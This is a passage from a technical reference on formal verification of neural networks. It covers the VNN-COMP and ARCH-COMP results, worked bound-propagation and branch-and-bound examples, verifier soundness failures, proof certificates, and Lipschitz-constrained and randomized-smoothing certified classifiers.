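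A proof requires two facts. Every state marked safe must satisfy the actual safety requirement, which here is that the car has not hit the wall, and from every state marked safe, the controller must lead to another state marked safe. Together, these facts show that a system that starts in a state marked safe stays safe indefinitely. Proofs about the seL4 kernel's invariants use the same reasoning.

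The 2025 competition had 12 cersyve instances. α,β-CROWN solved them all, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. NeuralSAT and PyRAT also found all six counterexamples, but NeuralSAT proved only four properties and PyRAT only two. CORA gave one wrong answer. The cersyve networks are much smaller than those of ACAS Xu, but the proofs were harder for most tools.

LSNC-ReLU, with 275 parameters and six inputs, concerns a controller that steers a drone to a target and keeps it there. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is lowest at the target. If every step reduces V, the drone must approach the target. Each instance covers the states for which V lies between two chosen values. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate it, so even a complete proof would apply to that approximation rather than to a real drone.

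### Controllers checked with the systems they steer

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory, but whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most research on these networks has ignored this, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to the states that lead to them. When this failed to prove the system safe, they refined the grid until they found starting points from which the original networks also let the aircraft collide. Networks can therefore satisfy many region properties and still give advice that leads to a collision.

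In a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, tools check neural network controllers together with the systems they control. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe running four tools on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks with 100 ReLU neurons each.

In the benchmark, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending. They must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. The pilot can follow each advisory with different accelerations, so the tools analyzed one case where the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and another where the pilot always chooses the worst.

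| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Holds | Holds |
| 22.5 | Holds | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight results, and each result took less than half a second. The networks could not have prevented the violations in the last two rows. Even with the strongest climb allowed, an acceleration of 10.7 feet per second squared, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 28.5 feet per second will be only 93 feet above it after two seconds. If it descends at 25.5 feet per second, it will be 99.5 feet above. The two aircraft would be at least 15 seconds apart horizontally throughout the test, so none of these violations is a near collision.

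Most of the other proofs cover a small set of starting states and a few seconds of motion. For example, an adaptive cruise controller must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes. The calculation is difficult because the tool must feed a range of states through the network, then through the equations of motion, and back into the network at the next step, and the range tends to widen each time. To limit this, tools divide the starting states into smaller boxes. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes for a drone that had to reach a given height and stay there, and the proof took 58 minutes.

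The training method can make such proofs easier. Sasaki and colleagues include two controllers of the same size for a robot that must avoid an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained in the usual way, on single states, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states.

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The smallest networks are not always the easiest to verify, because the requirement and the controlled system matter too. In one benchmark, a spacecraft approaching another craft must stay below a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. No tool has proved that it does so for the full range of starting states. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds.

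## VGG-16 and the other large networks in the verification competition

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. VGG-16, an image classifier in the same competition, has over 10,000 times as many, yet the best verifier in 2025 settled every VGG-16 instance. The same verifier gave no answer on more than a third of the instances for two image classifiers with fewer than 4 million parameters each. This is partly because of the competition's rules and partly because of the method its leading tools share.

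### The competition's rules

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop, according to its site, and the first competition, in 2020, had no ranking. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two tools, described the competition's main aim as standardising and sharing benchmarks. The competition ranked eight tools in 2024 and 13 in 2026.

A benchmark is a set of networks and properties. Whoever proposes it also sets a time limit for each instance, and these limits normally add up to no more than six hours. The teams that enter tools then vote on which benchmarks to use. Benchmarks that at least half of the teams choose form the regular track, and any others with a vote go into the extended track. Each team fixes its tool's settings before the organisers publish the final instances. The settings may differ between benchmarks, so a high score partly reflects expert tuning.

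The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processor cores or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Four of the eight tools ran on machines with graphics processors in 2024, and ten of the 13 did in 2026.

Since 2024, speed has not affected a tool's score as long as the tool finishes within the time limit. For each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool receives 100. The 12 cersyve instances therefore count as much as the 1,080 sentence-classification instances.

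α,β-CROWN had also won in 2024 and 2025. In the 2026 results, Ladner and colleagues place PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth, behind vibecheck. The laboratory at Stony Brook University that produced vibecheck also entered its older tool, nnenum, which came eleventh. That gap exaggerates the difference between them, because nnenum's developers entered it in only 12 of the 30 benchmarks.

### Bound propagation

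The best tools now use much the same method. Kaulen and colleagues describe them as converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The alarm network from the start of this reference is small enough to show both steps by hand:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
score = h1 - h2
```

Both readings lie between 0 and 1, and the score must never fall below −0.5. Fixed ranges gave a lower bound of −1, which was too loose to prove this.

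Linear bound propagation replaces each uncertain neuron with a straight line. The first neuron is always on, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h1 is exactly x₁ + x₂. The second neuron receives x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1, so it may be on or off. Its output is 0 at the lower end of that range and 1 at the upper end. The straight line between these two points is never below the true output, which means that h2 is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. Substituting this into the score gives:

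```
score ≥ (x1 + x2) - (0.5(x1 - x2) + 0.5)
      = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 - 0.5
```

The right-hand side has its minimum, −0.5, when both readings are 0, so the requirement holds, and the proof needed no split. This bound is tighter than the one from fixed ranges because x₁ and x₂ stay in the formula until the last step.

In a deep network, the tool starts with a formula for the output and works backwards. At each layer it replaces every uncertain neuron with a line above or below it, whichever keeps the bound valid, until the formula contains only the inputs. The formula is then linear, so the tool can find its lowest value by setting each input to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

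If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the lines are:

```
α·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u(z - l) / (u - l)      for any α from 0 to 1
```

The lower line has an adjustable slope, α, the first letter in α,β-CROWN's name. Suppose we want to show that the alarm score never exceeds twice the second reading. The score minus 2x₂ equals (x₁ − x₂) − h2. The lower line shows that this is at most (1 − α)(x₁ − x₂), and therefore at most 1 − α. Setting α = 0 leaves open the possibility that the score exceeds twice the reading by as much as 1, but setting α = 1 lowers the limit to 0, which completes the proof. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes the way training searches for good weights, by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that improves the result.

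How loose the upper line is depends on the range of the neuron's input. The gap between the line and the neuron's actual output is widest at z = 0, where it is 0.5 if the input runs from −1 to 1 but only 0.05 if it runs from −0.1 to 0.1. Questions about a small range of network inputs therefore have tight bounds, and many neurons in a large network may need no line at all because their inputs never cross zero.

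### Branch and bound

If the requirement is stricter and the score must never fall below −0.1, the bound of −0.5 is too weak to prove it. The verifier then splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. It can divide an input's range, or handle the cases where a neuron is on and off as separate parts.

| Part of the problem | What replaces h2 | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
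| All readings | At most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x₁ at most 0.5 | At most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/3 | −0.33 |
| x₁ at least 0.5 | At most (2(x₁ − x₂) + 1)/3 | −0.17 |
| Second neuron on | Exactly x₁ − x₂ | 0 |
| Second neuron off | Exactly 0 | 0 |

Halving the range of x₁ improves the bound, but not to −0.1, so the tool would have to halve the ranges again. Splitting on the neuron completes the proof in one step. A verifier drops each part whose bound meets the requirement and keeps splitting the rest. It also searches the remaining parts for an input that violates the property, since one such input disproves it.

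Each case also adds a condition that can tighten the bound. When the second neuron is off, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. If a proof needed a lower bound on x₂ − x₁, the input ranges alone would give −1. Adding β(x₁ − x₂), where β ≥ 0, can only lower the expression, and with β = 1 the sum is exactly 0, so the bound rises from −1 to 0. α,β-CROWN adjusts β along with the slopes. For the 2025 competition, its developers added a way to shrink the remaining parts of a problem. They report that this cut both the problem size and the running time by over half on networks that certify a controller's stability.

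Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of each of 150,528 inputs would give 2^150,528 boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks.

### VGG-16

VGG-16 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 instances, proving 17 properties and finding a counterexample to the other. nnenum settled 15 and PyRAT settled 14, both without a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues placed the benchmark in the extended track, so these results did not count towards the regular track's ranking.

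VGG-16's 138 million parameters are spread very unevenly across its 13 convolutional layers and the three fully connected layers that follow. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so the first such layer has 3.2 million neurons but only 1,792 parameters. The first fully connected layer has only 4,096 neurons but 103 million parameters, about three-quarters of the total. Because a verifier may need to split on neurons, not on parameters, this layer adds little to the number of possible cases despite holding most of the parameters.

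VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons, 45,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. A verifier can handle them more easily when a property lets only a few pixels change, because this affects few neurons. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who proposed the benchmark, chose at random which pixels may change.

Changing one colour value of one pixel can affect up to 576 neurons in the first layer, because the pixel lies in at most nine patches and the layer applies 64 sets of weights to each. In the second layer it can affect up to 1,600. The millions of other neurons in these two layers keep the values they had for the original photograph, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them with a line or split them into cases. The change spreads to more neurons in later layers, but if it is small, most of them stay on or stay off throughout.

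If every input value may change, no layer has this protection. This is the case in at least one of the 18 instances. α,β-CROWN settled all 18, so it either proved that instance or found a counterexample, but the published totals don't show which. So although the 17 proofs show that a verifier can process a network of this size, which is a considerable engineering result, they don't establish that a tool can prove VGG-16 robust to small changes across a whole photograph.

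The verifier also has more time, with an average limit of 20 minutes, which is 12 times the limit for the smaller classifiers discussed below.

### Large networks with few inputs

The next largest networks are in the cGAN benchmark, whose networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs each. Each network consists of two trained parts. The first generates a picture of the road with a vehicle at a requested distance, using one input for the distance and four for the surroundings. The second estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance when all five inputs vary within small ranges.

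Three tools settled all 21 instances in 2025, proving nine and finding counterexamples to 12. SobolBox, which runs the network on sampled inputs without analysing its weights, gave accepted answers on 19. Its "holds" answers are not proofs, but its score shows how much of a five-dimensional box a tool can explore by running the network many times. SobolBox gives up when more than 21,201 inputs vary, so it cannot handle the widest VGG-16 instances.

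The proof shows only that the generator and the distance estimator agree over the given ranges. If both were wrong in the same way, they would still agree, so the proof does not establish that the vehicle in the picture is where it should be.

The artificial networks with only two inputs are called TLL networks, short for two-level lattice, a way of building a function by combining simple linear functions with minimum and maximum operations. Their designer, James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, generated 30 random networks in each of eight sizes, from 8 linear functions to 64. Over this range, the parameter count grows almost 4,000-fold, from 17,000 to 67 million.

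Most of this growth comes from weights that are zero, because separate computations are stacked into one fully connected network. Fully connected layers have a weight for every pair of neurons, including pairs from different computations.

The time limit determines how many of the 240 generated networks enter the competition. In 2026 there were 32, with about ten minutes each, or four of each size if the selection was even. In 2025 α,β-CROWN had the best result on this benchmark, but a result for a 67-million-parameter network of this type is weak evidence about a dense network of the same size. Ferlez proposed the benchmark partly to see how general-purpose tools compare with the faster specialised algorithms that exist for these networks.

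### Smaller networks that are harder to verify

The competition also has ordinary image classifiers, smaller than cGAN and TLL, in which every input may vary. Two of them sort the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-100, a standard dataset, into 100 categories. They have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and 3,072 inputs each. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of their 200 instances (64.5 per cent), with 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. A single network sorts the larger images of TinyImageNet into 200 categories. It has 3.6 million parameters and 9,408 varying inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 87.5 per cent of its instances.

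These percentages partly reflect how the proposers chose the images. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, first removed every image for which bound propagation without splitting was enough. Each of the harder cases that remain has a limit of 100 seconds. A random selection of images would give higher percentages. The proposers of the VGG-16 benchmark described no such filter, so the gap between 100 per cent on VGG-16 and 64.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 reflects the choice of images as well as the networks.

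The following table gives more of the 2025 results. PyRAT provides a second view, since α,β-CROWN reaches the maximum on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 86 of 200 |
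| Small image classifiers | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 | 148 of 180 |
| Logic puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| Cersyve safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

PyRAT settled a larger share of instances on networks with up to 68 million parameters than on puzzles with at most 35,000 parameters. The number of varying inputs is a better guide to difficulty than the parameter count, but it fails here too, because the puzzles have no more than 100 inputs. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the puzzles from the kind of logic problem that Katz and colleagues used in their NP-completeness proof. Restricting the inputs to 0 or 1 still leaves up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

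The difficulty depends mainly on how many neurons remain uncertain after the tool has computed its bounds, and on how much slack the requirement leaves. Neither quantity can be read off the network's size. They can even differ between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, exploits this to make old benchmarks harder. It rewrites a network so that neurons that were always on or always off become uncertain. In the alarm network, for example, someone could replace the first neuron with two:

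```
h1 = 1 + ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2)
```

When x₁ + x₂ is above 1, only the first ReLU is on, and when it is below 1, only the second is. In both cases h1 still equals x₁ + x₂. The network's output is unchanged for every input, but it now has three uncertain neurons instead of one.

Network size still sets a minimum for computation and memory, because every bound requires at least some passes through the network's weights, which must fit into memory together with the intermediate formulas. For 2026, nnenum's developers changed how it stores convolutional layers to save memory. David Shriver's Agate, another 2026 entry, processes fewer parts of the problem at a time on large networks. The parameter count is therefore a fair indicator of whether a tool can load a network and compute a first bound, but a poor indicator of whether that bound will be tight enough.

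### Wrong answers in the 2025 results

The totals above assume that the answers are right. In 2025 the organisers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore decided to score the competition twice, once applying the properties exactly and once allowing a tolerance of one part in a million (Wu 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*).

This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors and ordinary processors often add in different orders, and one pass through a network involves millions of additions. If two categories have almost equal scores, the order can change which one the network picks.

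The following table gives the regular-track results under both scorings. The wrong answers include claimed violations with no counterexample.

| Tool | Exact: score | Exact: wrong answers | With tolerance: score | With tolerance: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
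| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

Wu described the effect on the ranking as minor, since only fifth and sixth place changed, but the effect on the number of wrong answers was much larger. On CIFAR-100, for example, NNV had the best result of any tool under the exact scoring, with 190 answers of "holds" out of 200. α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 instances. These add up to 219, so on at least 19 instances the organisers credited NNV with a proof and α,β-CROWN with a counterexample to it.

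The scoring with tolerance removed 19 of NNV's answers, and NNV's total score fell by 99 points, almost exactly the number it had earned on CIFAR-100. By the same arithmetic, SobolBox and α,β-CROWN both received credit for opposite answers on at least 362 instances of the sentence classifier benchmark. The exact scoring was therefore more lenient towards unsound tools than the scoring with tolerance.

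NNV probably produced its CIFAR-100 answers using conformal prediction, which the tool's developers describe as giving only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues don't state which method produced each answer, but NNV's other methods settled only 59 per cent of the far smaller ACAS Xu instances. Conformal prediction runs the network on random inputs from the allowed region, measures how much the output varies, and calculates a range that should contain the output for most further random inputs. It scales well because it treats the network as a black box.

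A guarantee about most inputs is weaker than one about all of them. Suppose one input in a million within the allowed region changes the network's answer. A test of 10,000 random inputs would miss all such inputs 99 per cent of the time. That may not matter to someone worried about random noise, but an attacker searches for these rare inputs. The competition's rules have no separate category for answers that cover only most inputs, so they earned the same 10 points as a proof.

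### Other ways that verifiers fail

SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed to catch wrong answers, has networks with 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 inputs. Every property in its 2025 version was false, but the organisers did not use this in the scoring. A tool that claimed a proof on one of these instances lost points only if another tool found the planted counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues proposed using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions.

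The 2026 version adds a second type of network, and its description no longer states that every property is false. If some are now true, a tool that always reports a violation can't do well, but a single claimed proof is no longer enough to show that a tool has a bug.

Logic puzzles test the same thing, with known answers of both kinds, and the tools did better on them. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 puzzles, and only SobolBox gave wrong answers (33). But the puzzle networks have a single hidden layer, so they don't test the code that handles convolutions or other complicated layers.

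A serious error appeared in that code in 2024. Marabou, a verifier by a team that includes Katz and Barrett of the Reluplex paper, finished third that year. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes how the α,β-CROWN team then discovered that Marabou was unsound on small image transformers. Marabou passed part of the problem to the Gurobi optimiser, which could report that no counterexample existed in cases where one was expected. Six of the 13 tools in 2026 can use Gurobi, so their trusted base also includes its code, at least on some benchmarks.

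Agreement between tools is weaker evidence that a claimed proof is right when the tools share code or methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered in 2026, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, and Bright reimplements methods from the same papers. A bug in the library or a mistake in the papers could lead the tools to give the same wrong answer. Agreement between tools that use different methods, such as nnenum and α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu, is stronger evidence.

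Tools can also differ in how they read a property file. Until 2026 the competition's file format for properties, VNN-LIB, had no precise syntax and no standard program for reading it. Each team wrote its own, and Ladner and colleagues report that these programs accepted subtly different files. The new version has a formal grammar and comes with standard programs for reading it.

Rounding affects proofs as well as counterexamples. PyRAT's developers claim that its bounds allow for rounding errors on CPUs, but they make no such claim for GPUs. They ran it on a CPU-only machine in 2025 and chose one with a GPU in 2026.

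ACT, which an Australian team entered in 2026, partly guards against its own bugs. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value falls within the bounds it has computed. A value outside the bounds proves that ACT has a bug. The check can't prove that the bounds are right, but it doesn't require a second tool or a known answer to compare against.

### Proof certificates

A stronger safeguard would be for the verifier to write down its proof so that a separate, much simpler program could check it. SV-COMP's correctness witnesses serve this purpose for software. For the alarm network and the requirement that the score never falls below −0.1, the certificate could be two lines long:

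```
if x1 ≥ x2:  score = 2·x2       ≥ 0
if x1 < x2:  score = x1 + x2    ≥ 0
```

The checker would confirm that the two cases cover every input, that each formula follows from the network's weights, and that neither formula can fall below −0.1. It wouldn't need a record of how the verifier chose which neuron to split on. For a larger network, the certificate would also list the values of α and β used in each case, and the checker would recompute the bound from them. A bug in the search, the graphics code or the tuning could then waste time but not produce a false proof.

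The drawback of a certificate is its length, since it needs an entry for every case the verifier closed. For ACAS Xu's property 6, which took Reluplex 548,496 splits, the certificate would have more than half a million cases. For VGG-16, checking each case would also involve a pass through a network with 138 million parameters. The checker could need nearly as much computing as the verifier used for the final step of each branch, as the validators do in the software competition.

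Kaulen and colleagues cite three projects on generating such proofs for networks, one from 2022 and two from 2025, including one by NeuralSAT's developers. They describe requiring proofs from every tool as a longer-term goal, and the 2026 rules did not yet require them.

A certificate would remove the need to trust the verifier's code, but the arithmetic would still have to be trusted. A checker that works with exact fractions proves a property of an idealised network that never rounds. To cover the network as it runs, the certificate must also bound the rounding error of each operation, which depends on the order of the additions and hence on the machine. For the 2026 competition, the organisers avoided the problem by fixing one version of the software that runs the networks. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle whether a given counterexample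 is valid on other implementations.

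## Large image classifiers designed to be certified

Unlike VGG-16, which was trained only for accuracy, some image classifiers are designed to be certified. Their designers constrain every layer so that the scores can't change faster than the input does. One pass through the network then gives both an answer and a distance within which the input can change without changing that answer. The largest network of this kind, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) describe in *LipNeXt*, has 2 billion parameters, over 14 times as many as VGG-16.

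### The certified radius

A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. Distance here means straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number.

The alarm network's first layer turns the readings x₁ and x₂ into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which lengthens every movement by a factor of √2. ReLU never lengthens a movement, and the final subtraction, h1 − h2, lengthens one by at most another factor of √2, so L is at most √2 × √2 = 2. When the sensors read 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 1.2, which is 0.7 above the alarm threshold, so the alarm must stay on for any movement shorter than 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. This limit is exact, because the alarm turns off if the second reading drops by 0.35. At readings of 0.4 and 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.25, which is correct but smaller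 than it could be, because the nearest readings that turn the alarm off are 0.35 away.

An image classifier has one score per category, and its answer changes when the runner-up overtakes the leader. Suppose the input moves by a distance r. The list of scores then moves by at most L × r. If the top score falls by a and the runner-up rises by b, then a² + b² is at most (L × r)². The sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, and it is then √2 × L × r. The answer can't change while this is smaller than the gap between the two scores, which gives the formula:

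```
certified radius = (top score - runner-up's score) / (√2 × L)
```

For example, if L is 1 and the scores are 0.9 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the gap is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.28. In the worst case, cat and dog would both score 0.7 at that distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that also covers other ways of measuring distance.

### Building the constraint into the network

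Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the upper limit found by multiplying each layer's largest stretch is usually far too high to be useful. If each of 50 layers can stretch a movement by up to 1.2, the product is about 9,100, even if no single movement is stretched that much by every layer. A wide gap between scores can't certify a prediction when L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plotted the gap around a CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary classifier, ResNet-56, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

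Designers avoid the problem with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance. Each layer then has a stretch of exactly 1, and so does any product of them. Orthogonal matrices are hard to train because an ordinary update makes them no longer orthogonal. Some earlier designs added a penalty that pulled the weights back towards orthogonality but didn't guarantee it. Others recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers throughout training, which was slow.

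LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation. Exact rotations take a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues approximate them with the first few terms of a series. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The approximation errors build up, so the training program removes them once per pass through the training data.

Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution preserves every distance only if it does nothing but shift the image, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

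The constraint makes certification possible but doesn't guarantee a large certified radius. Training must also widen the gap between the top two scores, so the objective penalises correct answers when this gap is too small. With L = 1, certifying a radius of 1 requires a gap of 1.41.

### Results on ImageNet

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The best results were limited to small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, until *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet and extended them to ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of photograph, the same number that VGG-16 distinguishes. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) added orthogonal layers and computer-generated training images to produce LiResNet++.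 BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), made most of the convolutions orthogonal too.

The table below gives the figures Hu and colleagues report in *LipNeXt*. Each pair shows ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The smaller radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. The researchers trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius.

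| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 | 5.3 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 | 8.9 |
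| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 | 17.8 |

Hu and colleagues report that certified accuracy improved by 3 points at the smaller radius and 8 at the larger. Both comparisons somewhat favor LipNeXt. At the smaller radius, BRONet with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt with one twenty-third of the parameters. At the larger radius, the only earlier network in the comparison is LiResNet, which has 51 million parameters.

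The training times are for one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The largest LipNeXt takes only 1.7 times as long per epoch as BRONet, partly because it can train in a low-precision number format that BRONet's method doesn't allow. Hu and colleagues don't give the number of epochs, so the total training time is unknown.

Certified networks reached a billion parameters before LipNeXt. A 2023 design called SLL had 1.1 billion and reached 23.2 per cent certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet at the smaller radius, compared with 32.0 per cent for a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters. Within one design, though, size does help. On 400 of the ImageNet categories, making LipNeXt four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Larger networks are generally harder to verify after training, but here more images can be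 certified with the larger network.

### How small the radius is

When colour values run from 0 to 255, a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 to one value, 80 to each of ten, 25 to each of a hundred or 8 to each of a thousand, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 to one value, 11 to each of ten or about 1 to each of a thousand.

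Neither radius covers a change of even one step in every pixel value. Raising all 150,528 values of a photograph in VGG-16's format by 1 moves it a distance of 388/255, or about 1.5, though nobody would see the difference. Moving the camera slightly usually changes the picture far more. The certificates therefore concern deliberate, nearly invisible tampering and give little assurance about ordinary variation between photographs.

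### What the certificate proves and assumes

A network of this kind has a global property: for every pair of possible images, its scores differ by no more than the images do. Global properties are rare for networks this large, but this one is easy to satisfy, since a network that gave every image the same scores would also have it. It is useful because it implies local robustness at each image where the gap between the top two scores is wide enough. At the smaller radius, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 41.2 per cent of test images correctly with a certificate. It classifies another 15.8 per cent correctly without one, and those answers may or may not be robust.

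Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees the same mistake on all nearby images. Certified accuracy can count only correct answers because the test images are labeled, but a new photograph has no label to check the answer against.

The proof also assumes that the layers obey the constraint in the computer's rounded arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1 per cent too much, the whole network could stretch them by about 3 per cent too much, and every certified radius would then be about 3 per cent too large. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate's validity here depends on the arithmetic used in training as well as in certification.

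Programming errors can do much more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program behind GloRo, an earlier method that LiResNet builds on. They trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. The network still computed the same function, but the program now calculated a tiny Lipschitz constant. It reported 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test digits as correct and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of them.

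A second bug made the program certify any image whose scores were all equal, although the gap is then zero. The program's method of estimating L was also unsafe because it approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the program never certifies an answer that isn't robust. It uses exact fractions and approaches L from above. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden neurons, which must have at least 1.7 million parameters, computing L took hours, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. Certified accuracy was 35.95 per cent, 0.22 percentage points below the unverified program's. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some rounding problems remain. Still, their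 work comes closer than LipNeXt to the standard of the seL4 and CompCert proofs, though on a network about a thousandth the size of LipNeXt's.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing places no constraint on the network. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original network.

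The reason it works is that a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If even this classifier keeps its majority, every other classifier with the same share of votes does too. The result is a radius:

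```
certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here σ is the noise strength, p is the probability that the original network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. This formula groups all the other answers together, and Cohen and colleagues also give one that uses the runner-up's probability.

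Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Suppose all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same answer. If we accept a 0.1 per cent chance of error, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.60 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, which take ten times the computing, the radius rises by about a fifth, to 1.91.

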